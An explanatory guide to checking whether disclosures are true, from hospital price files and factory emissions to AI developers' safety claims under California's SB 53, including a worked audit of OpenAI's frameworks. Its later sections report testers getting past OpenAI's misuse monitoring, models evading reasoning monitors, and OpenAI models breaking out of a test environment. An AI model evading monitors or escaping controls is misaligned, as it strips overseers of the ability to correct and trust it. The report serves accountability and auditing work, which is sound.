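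The same arithmetic applies to safety results, where the best score is the lowest. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests. On a test of 100 such requests, the result will vary by about 3 percentage points from one run to the next. A developer that ran the test ten times, perhaps with slightly different instructions to the model, and reported only the lowest figure would publish a failure rate of 5% or 6%, even though every number in its system card would be accurate. A researcher can ask how many times the developer ran the test and whether it chose the settings in advance. The researcher can also rerun the test on the released model, which serves the same purpose as Arena's new votes.

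## Checking whether what was disclosed is true

Rerunning a developer's safety test works because the researcher gets the result without relying on the company. Any check on whether a disclosure is true needs a second source that the discloser does not control. A hospital can post its price file on time, in the right format and with every column filled in, and still list $900 for a scan that costs $2,000, and no one could detect the error from the file alone.

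Completeness is a poor guide to accuracy. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found that the data used in the agency's yearly analysis were 99% complete, but that figure doesn't measure whether the factories reported the right amounts.

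An organisation's own publications sometimes contradict each other, and these contradictions are the easiest evidence of error to find. *Tennessee hospital noncompliance with price transparency legislation for 8 common laboratory tests* compared the prices that each hospital gave in different places, such as its price file and its online estimator. The prices differed by $101.30 on average, and by as much as $1,012.40. If a hospital gives two prices for the same test on the same terms, at least one is wrong. Matching prices are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because one office may have copied the same mistake into both places.

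### Asking for the price by telephone

A researcher can also ask the organisation for the information without saying why. Medical Xpress' *Hospital prices vary for those who call to ask, report shows* (2023) covers a study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Merina Thomas and colleagues, who took this approach with 60 American hospitals. Between August and October 2022 they collected each hospital's online cash prices for vaginal childbirth and a brain MRI. Callers posing as patients then phoned each hospital to ask for its lowest cash price.

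| | Childbirth | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that gave a price both ways | 22 | 47 |
| Prices matched exactly | 3 (14%) | 9 (19%) |
| Prices within 25% of each other | 10 (45%) | 31 (66%) |
| Prices at least 50% apart | 9 (41%) | 12 (26%) |
| Correlation between the two prices | 0.12 | −0.17 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two prices rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. For MRIs, the correlation was slightly negative even though two-thirds of the pairs were fairly close, probably because a few extreme mismatches can have a large effect on a correlation. The share of prices within 25% is a better guide to what a patient would experience.

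Comparing only average prices would have hidden most of the problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. According to AuntMinnie's *Do hospital brain MRI online prices correlate with telephone quotes?*, the average MRI price at the study's top-ranked hospitals was $3,623 online and $4,138 by telephone, a difference of only 14%. A researcher should therefore compare prices hospital by hospital.

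A mismatch between the online and telephone prices doesn't prove that the website is wrong. The person who answered the telephone may not have known the price, and Thomas and colleagues urged hospitals to connect their online data better with the staff who talk to patients. The two prices may also cover different things, such as a birth with or without the doctor's fee. Callers can reduce this problem by asking every hospital what the price includes. If two callers get different answers from the same hospital, those answers are too unreliable to judge the website by. The best evidence would be the bill of a patient who paid cash. Some errors can be found without a second source, such as the $0 price that at least one top-ranked hospital listed for childbirth.

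### Comparing hospitals' files with insurers' files

Since July 2022, most American health insurers have also had to publish the prices they negotiate with hospitals. Each negotiated price should therefore appear in two public files, one from the hospital and one from the insurer.

*Cross-Validation of Insurer and Hospital Price Transparency Data* (Henderson and Mouslim, 2024) compared the maternity price files of 26 Mississippi hospitals with those of the state's dominant insurer. The two sources together covered 1,227 combinations of hospital and service, but only 200 (16.3%) appeared in both. Where both listed a price, 77.4% of the comparisons matched to the penny. This may understate the agreement, because hospitals sometimes listed several prices for one service, and the researchers compared each with the insurer's. If a hospital listed two different prices and the insurer listed one,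 at least one comparison had to fail.

In *The Majority of Hospital and Health Plan Reported Rates Diverge* (2026), the health data company Trilliant Health ran a larger comparison, covering 450 hospitals and the insurers Aetna and UnitedHealthcare, and found far less agreement.

| Services compared | Exact match | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity services, Mississippi | 77.4% | 84.4% |
| Hospital stays | 9.0% | 50.8% |
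| Outpatient digestive procedures | 10.8% | 41.7% |
| Outpatient orthopaedic surgery | 11.7% | 47.4% |

(The company's conclusion describes fewer than half of the prices for hospital stays as within 10%, which contradicts the 50.8% in its findings.)

The studies covered different insurers, services and dates, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Some mismatches may come from definitions, since one file could list a daily rate and the other a price for the whole stay. For three common endoscopies, hospitals' prices for Aetna patients averaged about 60% of the prices in Aetna's own files. Typing mistakes should produce differences in both directions, so a consistent difference suggests that the hospitals and Aetna define the price differently or that one side's files are systematically wrong. Other mismatches look like plain errors. For a colonoscopy with a biopsy, Legacy Emanuel Medical Center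 listed $203 and the insurer listed $6,707.

Insurers' price files are not a reliable benchmark either. Georgia APCD's *Transparency in Cost Data*, which uses the state's insurance claims database, compared insurers' published prices with what they paid. Only 7% of claims could be matched to a published price for the same insurer, procedure and provider. Of those, 57% fell within the published range, 29% were above it and 14% were below. The insurer Centene published a single price of $11,317 for one provider's knee replacement fee, but the median payment was $1,646. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because the claims dated from 2024 and 2025 and the price files from January 2026. The files also leave out codes that raise the price of complicated cases.

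The Georgia analysis also shows that a vague claim can score well on accuracy. Aetna published a range of $389 to $3,889 for one provider's knee replacement fee, and every payment fell inside it, so Aetna scored 100%. Cigna published an exact price of $2,113 for another provider, but every payment was higher, so Cigna scored 0%. Yet a patient learns very little from a range as wide as Aetna's. Researchers should report how precise a claim is as well as whether it is true.

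The regulator could make these comparisons itself. GAO found in 2024 that CMS had no assurance that hospitals' price data were complete or accurate. CMS checked that files contained the required kinds of price, but did not routinely check the prices themselves. Officials said the law did not require them to and they lacked the resources. CMS had never fined a hospital for inaccurate or incomplete data, although people who use the files told GAO about knee replacements priced at more than $1 million.

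GAO suggested that CMS could check random or risk-based samples, and compare hospitals' prices with insurers' to decide which hospitals to examine. CMS can now ask a hospital for the documents behind its prices. If 5% of a hospital's prices were wrong, checking 60 of them at random against its contracts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

A risk-based sample finds more errors per check than a random one, but it exaggerates how common they are. That probably helps explain why CMS, which mostly reviewed hospitals after complaints, failed 74% of them, while the inspector general estimated a 46% failure rate nationwide from a random sample. The two also used different checklists, which may explain part of the gap.

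### Testing food and air

Researchers can sometimes check a disclosure by testing the product. Anyone can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory, and the manufacturer does not choose which carton. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Clear, standardised labels can therefore be wrong about half the time. The figure does not show that companies were exaggerating, since a product with more vitamin C than its label states also counts as misstated. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

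Competitors have done some of the checking since then, because they have laboratories and a motive. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as containing pomegranate juice. The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile investigating POM's own health claims, so a competitor that exposes a false claim may be making false claims of its own.

Air pollution is harder to trace to its source. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that factories reported to the EPA with readings from the agency's air monitors. When factories reported large drops in emissions, the monitor readings did not always fall by a similar amount. This mismatch is grounds for suspicion, but monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, so a factory could make a real cut that barely changes the reading.

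They also looked at the digits in the factories' reports. In many sets of measurements that span a wide range, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to:

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This happens because a quantity starting with 1 has to double before it starts with 2, while one starting with 9 only has to grow by 11% before it starts with 1 again. People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton expected to find it in the reports for chemicals whose monitor readings roughly followed it. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit, which suggests that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately.

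The digit test is cheap and needs no measurements of the factory, but it can't identify which reports are false. It also misses consistent understatement, which only an outside measurement can reveal. If every factory halved its true emissions before reporting them, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged. The test is better at finding guessed or invented numbers, and it can track changes in accuracy over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to show that lead reports became more accurate after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001.

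A more direct method is to calculate how much pollution the monitors would detect if the companies' reports were right, and compare that with the actual readings. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, describes a study that did this for benzene and concluded that refineries had under-reported their emissions by as much as 28 times.

### Auditors that the company does not choose

Outsiders who cannot take the measurement themselves rely on an auditor, who may depend on the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative.

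The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that publishes evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants under the new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not reward a good result.
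- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% really did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. So of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, and at least 52 of those received a false pass. The auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. In hiring audits, a researcher would look for the same kind of clustering around an impact ratio of 0.8.

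*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), the full report on the trial, concludes that auditors reported more truthfully under the new system and that the plants responded by polluting less. The fall in pollution matters because audits could have become more truthful without it. The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, since random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together.

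Disclosure laws commonly let companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Employers in New York City hire the auditors who check their recruitment software, and Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay theirs. Neither law requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

### Which claims about AI an outsider can test

AI developers' statements range from claims that anyone with an internet connection can test to claims that only employees could confirm.

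| Claim | What an outsider can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 92% on this public test" | Rerun the test | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
| "The product refuses to help make weapons" | Try many requests | Whether an untried request would work |
| "We trained on this dataset" | Check whether the model predicts its text unusually well | How much of the dataset the developer used |
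| "We trained on nothing else" | Look for signs of unlisted data | Whether anything else is missing |
| "Outside experts tested the model before launch" | Ask the experts | What the developer did with their findings |
| "No employee can copy the model alone" | Almost nothing | Whether the control exists and works |

**Test scores.** A researcher can check a published score by rerunning the test, but a different result doesn't by itself show that the published score is false. Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researcher should run the test several times. If the developer published 92% and five reruns all score between 88% and 90%, chance probably doesn't explain the gap. But the developer may have used different instructions, let the model reason for longer, given it tools, counted the best of several attempts, or updated the model since. The researcher should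 copy every setting in the system card, record the exact model version, and then change one setting at a time to see whether any reasonable choice produces 92%. The researcher should do this soon after release, before the developer withdraws that version. If no reasonable setting produces the published score and the developer won't explain how it got it, the score is probably wrong or misleading.

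A rerun can also reproduce an inflated score. Shen and colleagues point out that a test is valid only if the model has not already been exposed to the questions. If the questions were in the training data, the model may repeat memorized answers and score too high both times. To check for this, the researcher can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score drops.

**Training data.** Shen and colleagues distinguish between whether a developer used the training data it lists and whether the list leaves anything out.

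A researcher can partly test whether a developer used the training data it listed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it was trained on. The researcher can compare the model's probabilities on pages from a listed source with those on pages it cannot have been trained on, such as newer ones from the same website. The two sets have to be alike in subject and style, or the model may do better on one for other reasons. Many closed products don't reveal these probabilities, so the test can't be used on them.

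Outside researchers can disprove a claim that a disclosure is complete by finding one unlisted source, but proving the claim is practically impossible for them because they have to know what to look for. Models memorise text that they never reproduce, so failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. Extracting a passage isn't conclusive evidence that it was. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data.

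Website owners can prepare better evidence by planting an invented sentence that contains a random six-digit number. If a model later completes the sentence correctly, it is very unlikely to have guessed, since a guess has a one in a million chance of being right. Failure would be little evidence that the model was not trained on the sentence, since a model may not memorise a sentence it saw only once.

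Questioning a chatbot can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned, because these facts leave no trace in the model. Shen and colleagues also conclude that the general facts California's AB 2013 requires, such as a range for the number of data points, are too broad for anyone to verify with access only to the model. OpenAI's California page is so vague that it gives a researcher almost nothing to test.

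**Internal safeguards, internal use and security.** An outsider can test the safeguards on a released product but not those inside the company. A theft would show that a developer's security was worse than it claimed, but the absence of any known theft doesn't show that it was good. Confirming such claims takes someone who can read access logs, question staff or try to break in with permission. SB 53 does little to help the public check them. The bill would originally have made developers publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but later amendments had them send summaries to the state in confidence instead, according to the California Assembly analysis.

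Because so many claims are untestable, a researcher should not publish a single accuracy rate. If a safety report makes 40 factual claims, and the researcher can test 15 and confirms 13 of those, then 87% of the testable claims are true. The share of all 40 that are true could be anywhere from 33% (13/40) to 95% (38/40). It may well be lower than 87%, because a company has more reason to be careful with claims that others can check.

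### Outside evaluators

Some organisations test AI models before release with the developer's cooperation. They can see things the public can't, such as a model without its filters, and their accounts help check the developer's claims about its own testing. But they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can usually set the terms. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, much like the auditors in Gujarat.

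The weight an evaluation deserves depends on the evaluators' terms of access. A good evaluation report states which version of the model they tested, how long they had, whether they could read the model's reasoning, who paid them, and whether the developer could edit or block publication. If the developer changed the model after the test, the results may not apply to the version on sale. A statement that outside experts tested a model is easy to confirm by asking them, but it would be true even if they had spent only two days testing an early version.

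### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a published statement about internal safeguards is false. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California protects them in two different ways:

| What the employee reports | Who has protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| A violation of the law, including a false statement that SB 53 forbids or a failure to follow the company's own framework | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it |
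| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, where no law has been broken | Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |

Critics have focused on how few people the second kind of protection covers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Its publisher, the San Francisco Public Press, describes the law as protecting only select safety staff, and only in cases of serious harm or extreme risk. This is a strong objection if the aim is early warning, since an engineer outside the safety team could notice a danger that breaks no law and not be protected for reporting it. It matters less for checking whether published statements are true, because any employee can report a false one. *More on SB 53* makes the opposite criticism,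 arguing that California already had significant whistleblower protections and that the new ones have serious side-effects.

Other gaps do make statements harder to check. The protections cover employees but not contractors or outside evaluators, and LawAI notes that developers often use contractors for safety testing. The people best placed to say whether a test took place may therefore be unprotected. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue, but commentators disagree about what they could win. LawAI expects them to be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation.

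SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Those reports may never reach the public, partly because the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to journalists or academics, so an employee who gives a researcher proof of a false statement is taking a risk. The researcher should look for a way to confirm the evidence without identifying the employee, such as a date in a public document or an outside evaluator's account of the same test.

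## Auditing a frontier developer under California's SB 53

SB 53's duties range from posting a document to telling the truth about events inside the company, so an audit needs most of the methods described above. OpenAI is a good worked example. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI denied both accusations, and most of the documents in dispute are public.

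### The duties and who can check them

The auditor first splits the statute into separate duties and asks who could tell whether a developer had met each one. The duties below come from the statute's text in AGORA's archive.

| Duty | Who has it | Who can see whether the developer complied |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework covering ten topics | Large developers | Anyone |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Anyone, for promises about publication; otherwise mostly nobody outside the company |
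| Review the framework at least once a year | Large developers | Nobody outside, unless the developer announces the review |
| Publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification | Large developers | Anyone can see the new text; nobody outside can see when the company made the change |
| Publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Anyone |
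| Send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developers | The state only |
| Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days | All | The state only; nobody outside, if the developer keeps quiet |
| Report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury within 24 hours | All | The authority that receives the report |
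| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All | Anyone can read the statement; often nobody outside can check it |
| Make no such statement about following its framework | Large developers | As above |
| Describe and justify redactions | All | Anyone |
| Keep the unredacted information for five years | All | Nobody outside |

The transparency report is the easiest to check. Every frontier developer's report must include seven facts: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

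A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But a report with no marked redactions can still be incomplete, because the law requires only summaries from large developers, and a company can leave an awkward fact out of a summary.

SB 53 is loosely worded where only the state can see whether developers comply. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four subjects: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures around it, and who is responsible for them. Outsiders can't find out whether any developer's summary covers all four.

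Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the definition did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

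SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. The law's text provides no equivalent defence for a large developer that fails to follow its framework, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

### Enforcing rules that the company wrote

Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking a rule that the developer wrote for itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". The same conduct can therefore break the law for one developer but not for another that promised less.

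The company can also change the rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes and did not mention 30% at all. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

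An auditor should compare the full texts of successive versions instead of relying on the company's summary. SB 53 requires a justification for changes but not a list of them. Version numbers are also unreliable. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with a changed text without giving it a new label.

The 30-day limit also makes it harder to tell whether a developer has broken a promise. Suppose a developer promises outside testing of every model. On 1 June it drops the promise internally, on 10 June it releases a model without the test, and on 30 June it publishes the new framework with its reasons. An auditor who checked on 10 June would see a broken promise, but the developer could answer that the promise no longer existed. The statute has no rule on whether an unpublished change takes effect. A court might well reject the developer's answer, because the law requires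 it to publish the framework it follows.

### Extracting the commitments

The auditor takes the framework in force on the day of a release and copies every sentence in which the company states what it does, will do or may do. A sentence in the present tense, such as "we test every model before release", counts as a firm commitment. Zhu counted 61 commitments in one version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, so one person can work through a framework in a few days.

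The auditor enters each commitment in a table with four columns: the commitment, the event that triggers it, the evidence an outsider would expect to see if the company had kept it, and the evidence found. The auditor should copy qualifiers such as "where appropriate" into the table, since the company may rely on them later. The auditor must fill in the third column before opening the system card. Otherwise, the auditor may treat whatever the company published as what it had promised.

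For OpenAI, choosing the right document takes some work, because the company has two.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 of its Preparedness Framework | None needed yet |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Preparedness Framework, on the best reading |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex | Preparedness Framework, on the best reading |
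| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| June to September 2026 | OpenAI releases the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Frontier Governance Framework |

Since May, OpenAI has identified its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California law. For February, the auditor has to infer which document applied. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex under the Preparedness Framework, and when the Midas Project accused it of breaking that framework, it disputed the meaning of the wording and did not claim that the document had no legal force. If the Preparedness Framework didn't count, OpenAI would have needed another published framework between January and late May, and not having one would itself have been a violation.

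### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. This rating is for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework tied to this rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

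OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains four commitments for models rated High for cybersecurity. The table compares them with what the company published in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Commitment | Trigger | Evidence expected | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | High rating | Description of the controls and an assessment of them | General description |
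| Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard | High rating and release to customers | Description and test results | Detailed description; test results, including successful attacks |
| Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard | High rating and large-scale use inside the company | Description and reasons to think them sufficient | Monitoring of internal use, which OpenAI concedes is not adequate for a formal safeguards report; OpenAI denies that the commitment applied |
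| Contributions to better cyberdefence policies and tools | High rating | Named projects | An access programme for people who defend computer systems |

OpenAI is quite open about misuse in the system card. It reported that hired testers, who had worked with earlier models, found six ways to get past its monitoring software on all six sample requests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. An auditor can confirm from this that the safeguards exist, but not that they meet OpenAI's High standard, because that requires a judgement OpenAI makes itself.

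The dispute is about the third row. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't require the safeguards.

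The framework does use the words "in conjunction with", but in a column that describes risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get around the company's own controls. The next column lists the safeguards, and its line about misalignment contains no condition about autonomy.

OpenAI has one reasonable argument from the layout. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could match each safeguard to a risk, and the misalignment safeguard fits the risk that involves autonomy. But that same line already limits the commitment to large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could easily have added a second condition. A separate table also lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy in any model with a High rating. If the cybersecurity line also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little.

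The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Model Republic, the Midas Project's own publication, names two other commentators who agreed. None of them is as neutral as a court would be, and a court might give some weight to what OpenAI intended.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on its experts' judgement and on substitute tests, including a public benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model deserved that rating, but treated long-range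 autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

Publishing the explanation helps OpenAI against a charge of making false statements, since readers of the system card could see what the company had done and why. It helps less against a charge of not following the framework, where good faith is no defence. It could also create another problem, because if the explanation materially changed what the framework required, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework with a justification. OpenAI presented the explanation as a clarification and promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions.

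The public documents therefore establish that OpenAI gave the model a High rating, that the unconditional wording was in force at the time, and that the company's internal monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need. Part of the trigger is large-scale internal use of the model, which the documents don't establish. OpenAI's system card describes a large monitoring system covering its staff's use of Codex, which suggests that the company did use the model on that scale.

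### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed at least three further violations by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in that framework to assign each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier. The framework's wording supports only part of this account.

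| Question | What OpenAI wrote in the framework | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there tiers in all four categories? | Its approach to harmful manipulation "remains exploratory" | No, only in three |
| Did OpenAI promise to assign tiers? | It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and reviews the tiers before accepting a risk | Partly |
| Does each tier have its own safeguards? | It applies "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to the model's capability | No |
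| Did OpenAI promise to publish the tiers? | It documents assessment results in a transparency report, and publishes "details" in system cards or other reporting | Not expressly |

OpenAI could use these qualifiers to defend its compliance with the framework, but SB 53 separately requires a transparency report to summarise the assessments a large developer conducted under its framework, and their results. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm in every category except harmful manipulation. If it made those estimates for GPT-6 Astra, the law required a summary of the results, and if it didn't, it departed from its framework. The auditor should look for an assessment of each risk under any name, because the law doesn't require the summary to use the word "tier".

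For cyber offence and biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI published results under its Preparedness Framework that readers can convert to tiers. The Tier 3 definition for cyber offence repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical", its highest rating, almost word for word, and the definitions for biological and chemical weapons match just as closely. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so anyone with both documents can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The missing label inconveniences readers and is at most a minor failure to comply.

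Loss of control is a more serious omission. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, although its category for AI self-improvement covers part of the subject, so there is no rating to convert. The risk is also central to the California law, which counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen. (Harmful manipulation is not on that list. OpenAI included it in a document that also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice.)

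OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the software that monitors their reasoning, at least when testers told them to. It added that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. The finding bears directly on the boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2, but readers can't tell on which side OpenAI placed the model.

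OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, as OpenAI (2026) wrote when it announced the newer document in May. This explains why the system cards use the older categories, but not where a reader could find the loss-of-control assessment.

Relying on the Preparedness Framework also creates a legal risk for OpenAI. If assessments made under it count towards compliance with the new Frontier Governance Framework, the attorney general could argue that its promises are binding as well. One of those promises is the misalignment safeguard disputed in February, which the new framework omits. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put that safeguard in place. By then the binding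 document contained only the general promise of appropriate mitigations, so conduct that may have broken the law in February might have been lawful in July.

The switch should have its own row in the audit. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until 28 May, replacing it was a material change that needed a published justification. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the new document addresses specific regulatory obligations, but didn't explain why the misalignment commitment was missing. The statute doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs.

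An auditor should check two more things before recording a violation. The first is whether the tiers appear in a separate public report, since OpenAI distinguishes in its framework between a transparency report and a system card. A separate report is unlikely, because Forlini looked at the system cards and OpenAI also pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks in its reply. The second is whether OpenAI revised the framework before the release. ConductAtlas found no sign of a revision on the framework's web page, but the auditor should check the document itself.

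### What only the attorney general could find out

No court is known to have ruled on either allegation by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. It has since acted against the company over other events, serving a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filing a lawsuit over cybersecurity incidents in November (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, so it could produce evidence relevant to the February dispute.

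With a subpoena, the state can obtain the records that would answer the remaining questions:

| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI use GPT-5.3-Codex internally on a large scale? | Logs of staff use |
| When did OpenAI first read the misalignment commitment as depending on autonomy? | Drafts and emails from the writing of the framework in 2025 |
| Why did its experts conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy? | Papers of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks |
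| Did OpenAI assess GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, and in which tier? | The written justification for accepting the model's risks |
| Did it report internal risks to the state on schedule? | Files at the Office of Emergency Services |

The record of when OpenAI settled on its reading matters most for the February case. OpenAI's explanation that the sentence was ambiguous would be much more believable if staff had discussed the autonomy condition in 2025. It would look like an excuse if the condition first appeared in emails the week before release. For September, the written justification should be enough. OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so either that document covers loss of control or the company has departed from its own procedure.

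### The same checks on four other developers

OpenAI has faced the most detailed allegations, but that doesn't show it complies less than its competitors, because a company that publishes more gives critics more to check. The auditor should therefore check the publicly visible items for every large developer. In the table, the framework dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the information on testing schedules from METR, and most of the information on revisions from Zhu.

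| Developer | Framework | Did it commit to a testing schedule by December 2025? | Public account of revisions | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | Some account of its one numbered revision; promises a changelog for the new framework | Missing safeguards and risk tiers |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Yes, in its voluntary policy | Changelog covering four versions, but the three earlier texts are no longer available | Binding document is thinner than the voluntary one |
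| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Yes | Some account of every revision | No separate evaluation published for an updated model |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Yes | Some account of its one revision | None from the Midas Project in its 2026 review |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No | None for any of four revisions | Released a model that exceeded its own limit |

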